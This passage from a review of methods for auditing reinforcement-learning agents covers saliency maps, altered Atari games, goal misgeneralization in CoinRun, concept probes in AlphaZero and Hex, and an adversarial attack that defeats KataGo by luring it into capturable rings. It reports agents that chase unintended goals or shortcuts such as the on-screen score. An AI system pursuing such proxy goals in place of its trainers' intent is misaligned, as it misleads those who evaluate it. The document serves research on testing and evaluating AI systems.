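The Atari results look even better for readable policies. The table below gives average scores from Delfosse and colleagues for SCoBots with human-pruned inputs and for deep networks trained on the same number of frames.

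| Game | SCoBots | Deep network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |

The comparison favours the SCoBots, though, because they received a nearly perfect list of objects, while the deep networks had to learn to find the objects in the pixels. In Kangaroo, the SCoBots also had the extra reward for climbing. The same kind of network scored about 13,300 in an older version of Kangaroo, so the score of 790 is weak evidence of what networks can do.

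In scheduling, whether readable programs perform worse than neural networks depends on which networks they are compared with. On all 16 sets of problems, Hu and colleagues' programs beat a network that chooses among the same five rules of thumb. Other neural schedulers build or improve the schedule directly, and the best of these beat the programs on 13 of the 16 sets, often by a small margin. For problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the programs' schedules were 9.1 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 6.5 percent for the best neural method. For the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules were only 1.0 percent longer, compared with 1.7 percent. Some of the gap may come from limiting the programs to five rules of thumb rather than from making them readable.

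The clearest evidence that readable policies can perform worse comes from simulated robots. Before any pruning, Ringer and Tokic's trees of up to 1,024 leaves scored 5,023 on HalfCheetah, compared with 8,898 for the original network, and 1,815 on Walker2d, compared with 3,917. The HalfCheetah result is hard to reconcile with Kohler and colleagues' report that 64 nodes were enough to match a network on that task, particularly as Ringer and Tokic say they used the same method to extract the trees. Differences in the networks or in the details of the extraction may explain the discrepancy. In one of Ringer and Tokic's lunar-lander tasks, however, the tree outscored its network, 233 to 149.

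Rudin's claim was about data with meaningful features, and these results mostly fit it. Small readable policies do well when someone has already described the situation with a few useful quantities and the task doesn't require fine control of many joints. In other tasks, readable policies can perform worse, or someone has to find those quantities first.

### Measuring readability

Most of this research measures readability by size, because leaves and nodes are easy to count. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, and they build on a 2025 benchmark by Kohler and others that also uses small size as a stand-in for readability. They concede that a tree's content may matter more, since people could find a large tree with clear attributes easier to read than a small one with obscure attributes. The fertiliser program, which has only a handful of tests, suggests they are right.

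Kohler and colleagues also measure running time, on the theory that policies requiring less computation are easier for a person to work through. Their Python programs chose an action in 79 microseconds on average, compared with 466 for the networks. But the equivalent trees took 236 microseconds when run in a standard software library. A person would find the two versions about equally hard to work through, so running time partly reflects the software.

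The researchers also asked nineteen machine-learning practitioners to look at Pong policies from four methods and rate how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether the agent chose the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings on all three, followed by NUDGE's logic rules. The researchers acknowledge that the study was small and that they should repeat it with people outside machine learning.

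The ratings measure what participants thought they could see. The earlier study by Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, in which people searched for planted faults, comes closer to measuring what an auditor needs to know. An equivalent test for policies would be to show people a Pong program that follows the opponent's paddle and count how many notice this.

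## What do altered inputs and altered situations reveal?

When a policy is too big or obscure to read, an auditor can still change what the agent sees and watch what it does. Pomerleau did this with ALVINN when he replaced the grass in 32 images with a guardrail. Researchers have since blurred or covered a few pixels of a single image and measured how much the network's output changes, which is one way to make a saliency map. They have also changed the situation itself, for example by moving an object or removing an enemy, and let the agent keep playing.

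### Making a saliency map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Their method takes one frame of the game, $I$, blurs a small spot around the point $(i,j)$, and gives the network the result:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

Here $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the spot and fades to 0 around it, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The new frame is therefore blurry near $(i,j)$ and the same as before everywhere else. The brightness of the map at that point is

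$$S(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$$

where $z_a$ is the network's score for action $a$ with the original frame and $z'_a$ is its score with the blurry spot. The researchers did this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which for an 80 by 80 frame means 256 extra runs of the network per map. They chose a blur because the older method, covering the spot with a grey square, adds edges and colours that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly just makes its position less certain.

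A bright region means that blurring it changes the action scores, but not necessarily the action. Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If a blur changes these to 1, 2 and 0, the brightness is 1 and the agent prefers a different action. If a blur instead raises all three scores by 0.82, the brightness is again about 1, but the agent behaves exactly as before because these agents' action probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores.

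Dark regions can mislead too. As the ball approached the Pong agent, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to one opponent. They may be right, but the agent also had a memory and the method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that remembered where the ball had just been could produce much the same map. The method can also miss a cue when a second cue carries the same information, because the agent can still use the second when the first is blurred.

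### A planted shortcut

The method did expose a shortcut that the researchers had planted. In three games, they encoded a strong agent's move in a few "hint" pixels at the top of each frame and trained networks to copy that agent. Control networks got random hints. Both kinds of network scored at or above the human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. But the hint pixels were bright on the maps of the networks that relied on them.

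The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. After the plain videos, 35 percent chose the control agent and 48 percent chose the agent that was reading the hints. After the same videos with saliency maps, 58 percent chose the control agent, while eight students still chose the agent that was reading the hints.

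The maps also helped diagnose agents that played badly. Several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to ignore the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards and noticed that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

The hint pixels were an easier case than the opponent's paddle in Pong, because a competent player has no use for them and any brightness there on a saliency map is suspicious. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues could check a map against the truth only for the hint pixels, because they had added those pixels themselves. Nobody knows the true reason for an ordinary trained agent's actions.

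Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program on which many saliency methods can run. Engineers know every step of how the console works, so they can tell whether a saliency map of it is right. The team has tried this only in a small demonstration so far, which traces the path from the joystick to the screen. A console is also not a learned policy, and a method that works on the console could still fail on a policy.

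### Forty-six claims

Researchers have drawn many conclusions from saliency maps and tested few of them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents' behaviour. Those 11 papers contained 46 claims, of which 40 proposed an explanation and only 3 came with further evidence. For one of the three, that evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game.

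Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what could show this to be false. They recommend that a claim name the objects that are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result. Researchers can then test the claim by changing the game.

They distinguish three kinds of change:

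| Kind of change | Pixels | State of the game | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | blurring a spot |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | moving the player somewhere else |

In the study of causes, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that alters more than the experimenter intended. Saliency maps mostly use distortions, which produce images that the game never would, so the network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it behaves in normal play. To test a claim about what an agent has learned, an experimenter needs a semantics-preserving change, which keeps what the claim is about and alters something that shouldn't matter.

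Atrey and colleagues' best-known example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and scores quickly. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, they used a rewritten version of the game to shift the wall and its tunnel sideways. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew when the wall moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

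The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was. The experiment measured the map, not the agent's aim, so the agent may still have been aiming at some tunnels. But the original map was poor evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels wherever they are.

The second case study concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the score displayed on the screen was often as bright on the maps as the player. The researchers froze the displayed score, reset it to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, and the irregular changes did the most harm. So the agent was using the displayed score, which a person playing Amidar would ignore. The maps had highlighted a real shortcut, but they looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

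The third hypothesis was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed brighter when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found little relationship between brightness and distance. One of the five enemies showed a modest correlation in the expected direction (−0.275), but it shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved the enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't explain its behavior without other evidence. Recent work has not overturned this. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common way to score an explanation by removing the pixels it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. Removing unmarked pixels should do little harm. This tests whether the marked pixels matter, but not what the agent does with them.

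*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of networks that classify breast scans, warns that the score also depends on what the tester puts in place of the missing pixels. It cites earlier findings that some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's weights, and that several rank pixels little better than chance. Those results are for image classifiers, but similar methods are used on agents.

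*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps to measure how an agent's attention changes over training, which is more systematic than interpreting one map at a time. It mentions a 2021 study in which agents' maps grew more similar to human gaze records as the agents' scores improved. A person and an agent can look at the same paddle in a game for different reasons, so even a perfect match would leave some doubt about what the agent knows.

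### Making games easier

Changing the situation gives more direct evidence, but an agent may do worse in an altered game only because that game is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier. HackAtari, their collection of altered games, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs. In one version of Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a busy road, the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and coconuts are harmless or absent. In a version of Space Invaders, the shields are shifted sideways by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

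To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited 128 people online (134 according to the results section). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. People did better in 13 of the 15 altered games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

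Nearly all the neural agents trained on the original games, using several common methods, did much worse on the altered versions. The most resilient, trained with IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Its average over the larger set of altered games was still above that of human experts, so an agent's score can drop sharply while it still plays well.

SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree over named objects, had the smallest drop, at 20 percent overall and less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. Part of this advantage comes from their inputs, since repainting a car does not change its position in a list of objects. When the alteration changed the gameplay, all the object-based agents, including SCoBots, had large drops in most games.

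Blüml and colleagues take the drops as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts. The picture is more mixed in an earlier paper on the same collection, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, which also trained agents on the altered games themselves. These are some of its average scores:

| Alteration | Agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
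|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The Ms. Pac-Man result is the most informative. An agent trained on the new maze did about as well there as the first agent did on the old one, so the new maze was no harder to learn. The first agent had evidently learned to navigate only the maze it was trained on.

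In Kangaroo, even an agent trained without enemies scored nothing. With no monkeys to punch, it had to climb to the joey to earn much, and neither agent had learned to do that. The fall from 1,838 to 0 therefore reveals a missing skill, but it isn't evidence that the agent relied on a misleading cue.

The human scores also need some care, since they may come from as few as three players per game. People did worse at one-armed Boxing too, so that version wasn't easier for them. The people in the study were so bad at Pong that their scores had little room to fall, and the agent played about as well as they did even after its collapse.

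### A coin at the end of the level

A well-chosen change to an agent's inputs or situation sometimes reveals what the agent is doing instead of its intended task, which a fall in score alone does not. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The computer generates a new level each time, so the agents could not memorise a route. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

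When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as though it had a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The test ruled out "go to the coin" as a description of the agents' behavior, but it didn't rule out others, such as "go to the tall wall at the end." Further experiments showed that "move right" was the better description.

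Another of their tests shows that someone also has to decide what the right answer is. Agents trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so they were following colour more than shape. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the trainers wanted them to find yellow objects or lines, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

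It is easy to misread a partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A tester might conclude that the agent knew something about coins. But a crude program that just kept moving or jumping to the right got the coin in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often on the way. The difference is too large to be chance, but it could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (The paper promotes a company's own training method, but these two figures don't depend on it.)

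The CoinRun fault was fairly easy to repair. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The same remedy worked less well in a maze where the agents had to find cheese near the top right corner. They kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. It is hard to know in advance how much variety the training for a task needs.

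### Rings of stones

A striking failure of this kind involves KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program can improve on these suggestions by searching ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

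Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell to a losing value only one move before the capture.

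Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to the adversary. With 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. The adversary is a weak player, and amateurs beat it.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others have since used rings to beat several other leading Go programs. People can therefore understand and describe this weakness, unlike many failures of neural networks.

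Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar up to the network's 25th layer. In the 26th, a few channels (groups of units that apply the same calculation all over the board) differed sharply. A later version of KataGo, which had practised with rings, differed from the original at the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where in the network the problem lies, but doesn't explain what goes wrong there. The researchers didn't change any activations, so they can't be sure that these channels cause the blunders.

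KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win, losing all 50 games in one test. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against the same network.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: more of the same practice with rings, nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other, and a new Go program they trained with a *vision transformer*, a different type of network. New or retrained adversaries beat all three by capturing rings.

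| Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice with rings, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a fresh adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. KataGo also learned in each round to beat the adversary it had just faced. To a person, the rings in these attacks look like minor variations on one idea, and no ring is harder to defend against than another. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning how to defend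 against rings in general.

The vision transformer tested one explanation. KataGo's main developer had suggested that the program's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, learns a local way of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for larger groups. A vision transformer does not have that restriction, but it lost to the ring attack too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the training is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent who tries this attack.

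They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Another adversary got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, which revived one of the adversary's dead groups. This adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

### How much does a passed test prove?

Go players know that a surrounded group can die whatever its shape. If KataGo knew this and used it, it would protect its ring-shaped groups, so a handful of lost games is enough to show that it lacks this knowledge or doesn't use it. This inference holds only if the altered situation adds no other difficulty, which is why HackAtari's easier games are more convincing than harder ones would be.

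Passing a test proves much less. A program that defends one ring successfully may know the general rule, or it may know only about rings of that size in that part of the board. Even within one kind of situation, a run of successes doesn't rule out failure. A program that lost 5.8 percent of its games would still win 50 independent games in a row about 5 percent of the time, so KataGo's 50 wins in 50 games against the old adversary were barely consistent with a true loss rate of nearly 6 percent. More wins against that adversary would have lowered this figure, but they would not have shown how vulnerable the same network was to the retrained adversary.

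Thinking of the right test is the hard part. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the rings before their adversary did. The difference between a deliberate search and random tests can be large even in much smaller games. *When Actions Disappear*, a 2026 study, took away some of the legal moves of agents that had learned simple card games by self-play. An adversary that chose which moves to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 situations, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

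Training an adversary for every agent takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less because it searches directly for game settings in which an agent fails. Such searches can find failures that no tester would have imagined, but a person still chooses what the search may vary. Pomerleau's search over road positions and angles exposed the network that couldn't turn left. The same search on the highway network would never have produced the bridge, because every road it tried would have had grass alongside it.

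## Can known concepts be found inside a network?

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two nearly identical Go positions to find the source of a known weakness. Researchers can also start with a *concept* that an expert would expect an agent to know and look for it in the activations. A concept is any property of a situation that people can name, such as "the king is in check". To look for one, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the concept from a network's activations.

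McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so it could not have learned human concepts from people. Like KataGo, AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and estimates the result, and a search that looks ahead. The study examines only the network.

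### How a probe works

Probing for a chess concept takes five steps.

1. Choose a concept and write a program that computes it from a position. A simple one is whether the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop.
2. Use the program to label positions. McGrath and colleagues used between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games for each concept, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" where those were the only answers.
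3. Give each position to the network and record the activations in one layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, and its weights stay fixed throughout.
4. Fit a small model that predicts the label from those activations.
5. Test the model on 30,000 new positions, and compare its score with that of a model that receives only the raw input, which is mainly a list of which piece stands on which square.

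The small model is usually a *linear probe*, which adds up weighted activations much as ALVINN's units added up weighted pixels:

$$g(z) = \sum_i w_i z_i + b$$

Here $z_i$ is activation $i$, and fitting the probe sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also passes the total through $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to get a probability. Suppose a probe for "the king is in check" uses two activations, with weights of 3 and 2, and $b$ is −4. Activations of 1.5 and 1 give a total of 2.5 and a probability of 92 percent. Activations of 0.2 and 0.5 give a total of −2.4 and a probability of 8 percent.

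With 16,384 weights to set, a probe could easily fit accidental patterns in its training positions. McGrath and colleagues therefore looked for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(z_n)-c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

where $c_n$ is the label of position $n$. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

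For concepts with many possible values, the score is $r^2$, the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and 95 percent accuracy scores 0.9.

The comparison with the raw input matters because the input already contains all the information the network has about the position, and the network can only make that information easier to use. For example, the positions of the pieces determine whether a king is in check, but a weighted sum of pieces and squares captures this badly, because a rook on the king's file gives check only if nothing stands between them. If a probe does badly on the raw input and well on the tenth layer, the first ten layers have computed something close to the concept. Doing equally well on both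 is no evidence that the network computed it. McGrath and colleagues also tested probes on an untrained network, and with random numbers in place of the labels, which no probe could predict.

### Probing for a list of chess concepts

This way of auditing a neural policy is the closest to what a specialist does with a rule base, because it starts from a written list of expected knowledge. Much of the list came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers hand-wrote its method for scoring positions. McGrath and colleagues took the parts of that score, such as material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety and threats, and added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and pawn structures. They probed every layer of the network at many points during a training run of a million steps.

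McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier version of the study, give more of the individual results:

| Concept | How well a linear probe predicts it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score | badly until 16,000 steps; $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | increasingly well through the whole network |
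| Stockfish's scores for threats and for unequal combinations of pieces ("imbalance") | best in an early layer, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | badly, even at best |
| Number of pieces each side has | well everywhere, even from the raw input |

Many concepts became predictable at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave similar results. A few concepts scored close to zero throughout, and a disproportionate number of the low scores involved pawns.

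The probes' mistakes were also informative. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore this because its search follows an exchange of pieces to the end, while AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one. So the probe had probably picked up something that the network computes and the formula leaves out. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step the researchers tried, so they did not choose it for its striking result.

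They fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's estimate of the result from the concepts. When the formula used only piece counts, the relative values of the pieces after 128,000 training steps were close to the ones beginners learn. When it used broader concepts, material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

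Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training without seeing the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it had only a crude understanding of material. He saw king safety as the main difference between the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 steps. His account fits the formula well, which is some evidence that the concepts affect how AlphaZero plays. But the network may not use king safety to make its estimates, even if a formula can predict them from it.

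### Probes and play in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested both what a network contains and how the agent plays. They studied a Hex-playing agent that another researcher had trained with AlphaZero's method. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board.

They chose nine concepts from guides for human players. In a *bridge*, for example, two of a player's pieces touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. A *dead cell* cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, so playing there wastes a move.

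For the probes, the researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept. Boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the pattern was broken up. For the tests of play, they built 100 boards per concept on which the agent wins if it responds correctly to the opponent's move and loses if it doesn't. To test dead cells, they let the agent play on from a position with a dead cell and checked whether it left that cell empty.

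The two kinds of test mostly agreed by the end of training. The probes could detect the patterns that help a player connect, and the agent could use all of them to win. Results for dead cells were worse on both kinds of test, and the agent wasted moves on them in about 25 percent of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest this may be because a wasted move doesn't matter to the agent if the result stays the same. The agent's reward gave it little reason to learn not to fill dead cells, though a Hex teacher would probably still include that rule in a list of expected knowledge.

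One disagreement between the tests of play and the probes was that the test results began to improve first. The search apparently found the right moves by looking ahead, and the network learned the patterns later, as it was trained to predict the search's moves. So for part of training, an auditor who only watched the agent play might have credited the network with knowledge it didn't yet have.

The tests also gave conflicting results for *ladders*, sequences of forced moves along an edge of the board. The agent played the two ladder concepts correctly, but their probes scored only slightly better than a control in which the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. A rearranged board contains the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. Ladders may have so few possible arrangements that a probe can recognise them even on a rearranged board. If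 so, the probe's success is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not show that failing to recognise a pattern causes mistakes in play. All their winning boards also involve blocking an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so an agent that was good at blocking in general might pass several of the tests without recognising the particular patterns.

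### What a high score can hide

A common objection to probing is that the probe may learn the concept itself rather than find it in the network. A large enough probe could learn to recognise check from the raw board, so its success on a layer's activations wouldn't show that the network represents check. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with controls. Lovering and colleagues based their controls on the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed for probes of language models. McGrath and colleagues' comparisons with the raw input and an untrained network deal with the problem fairly well, because for many concepts the same kind of linear probe scores low on both and much higher on the trained network.

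Controls don't help when a concept nearly always occurs together with something else. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. If a network recorded only the paddle's height, a linear probe for the ball's height would still reach an $r^2$ of $0.996^2$, or about 0.99. The probe would do just as well on new positions from ordinary games, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the network tracks the ball.

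The obvious remedy is to test the probe on positions where the two differ, as in the altered versions of Pong. This is often harder in chess, where one change to a position affects many concepts. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its own king to check. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in danger, so an experimenter couldn't use that move to test the two kinds of danger separately.

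A network may also contain a concept without using it. A probe could predict imbalance from early layers of AlphaZero's network, but imbalance had almost no weight in the formula for the network's estimate of the result. The network might use imbalance to compute something else, or imbalance might be a by-product that does not affect play. To find out, researchers can change the activations that the probe uses and see whether the agent plays differently. Others have done this with probes for plans in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. McGrath and colleagues did not, and they warn that such a change may create activations that never occur in normal play, causing the later layers to output nonsense.

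### What a low score can hide

A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network has and uses. The driving network that stored an ambulance $a$ and a level crossing $c$ in one number, $h = a - c$, shows how. Its later units could nearly always read the ambulance back, but if $a$ and $c$ are independent and equally variable, the best linear probe for the ambulance gets

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)} = \frac{v^2}{v \cdot 2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

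where $v$ is the variance of each.

The penalty on the weights can have a similar effect. McGrath and colleagues imagine a group of 64 activations, one for each square, in which an activation is positive only if the opponent's queen stands on that square and can be taken. Together, these activations would represent the concept exactly, but a probe with few non-zero weights might use only those for the squares where players most often lose their queens, and so miss the other cases. They think this may partly explain why the concepts involving pawns did badly, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

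Sometimes a probe may do badly because the network's version of a concept differs from the human definition. Stockfish's score for threats combines which threats exist with how much each one matters. Probes predicted this score relatively badly but did well on specific threats, such as whether a player can take the opponent's queen. AlphaZero's network may therefore detect threats but weigh them differently from Stockfish. An auditor who saw only the poor result for the combined score could have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't detect threats.

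Researchers also have not agreed on the score at which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues trust a sharp rise in the score during training more than any particular value. This seems sensible, but it leaves an auditor without a clear threshold.

The other limitation is that even success on every probe would have been little evidence that the list of concepts was complete. Most scores levelled off or fell in the later layers, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts described mainly the earlier part of the network. They also tried a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without using labels. People could interpret some of these patterns, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

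### Looking for concepts that people lack

An agent that plays better than any person may know concepts that are missing from every expert's list. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for such concepts and tried to teach them to top grandmasters.

They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play over others. The researchers assumed that it often does so for a reason, and that the reason corresponds to a weighted sum of activations, as in a linear probe. But they had no labels, so they looked for weights that distinguish the chosen line from a rejected one:

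$$\min_{v}\ \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line and the rejected line, respectively, and $v$ is the list of weights that represents the concept. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice the method has to require some minimum difference. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the chosen line with several rejected ones makes it less likely that $v$ reflects an incidental feature of one position.

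Most of the weights this produces are of no use, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

The first filter was *teachability*. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected other positions where the same inequalities held. They taught an early version of AlphaZero the finished version's moves in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they taught other copies with random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Copies taught with a concept's positions also became better at random positions than copies taught with random ones, so the concept's positions seem to have taught some general chess as well.

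The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its weights more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters. A concept that passes is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a player may still have had the idea.

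Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first attempted some puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new ones. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

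| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
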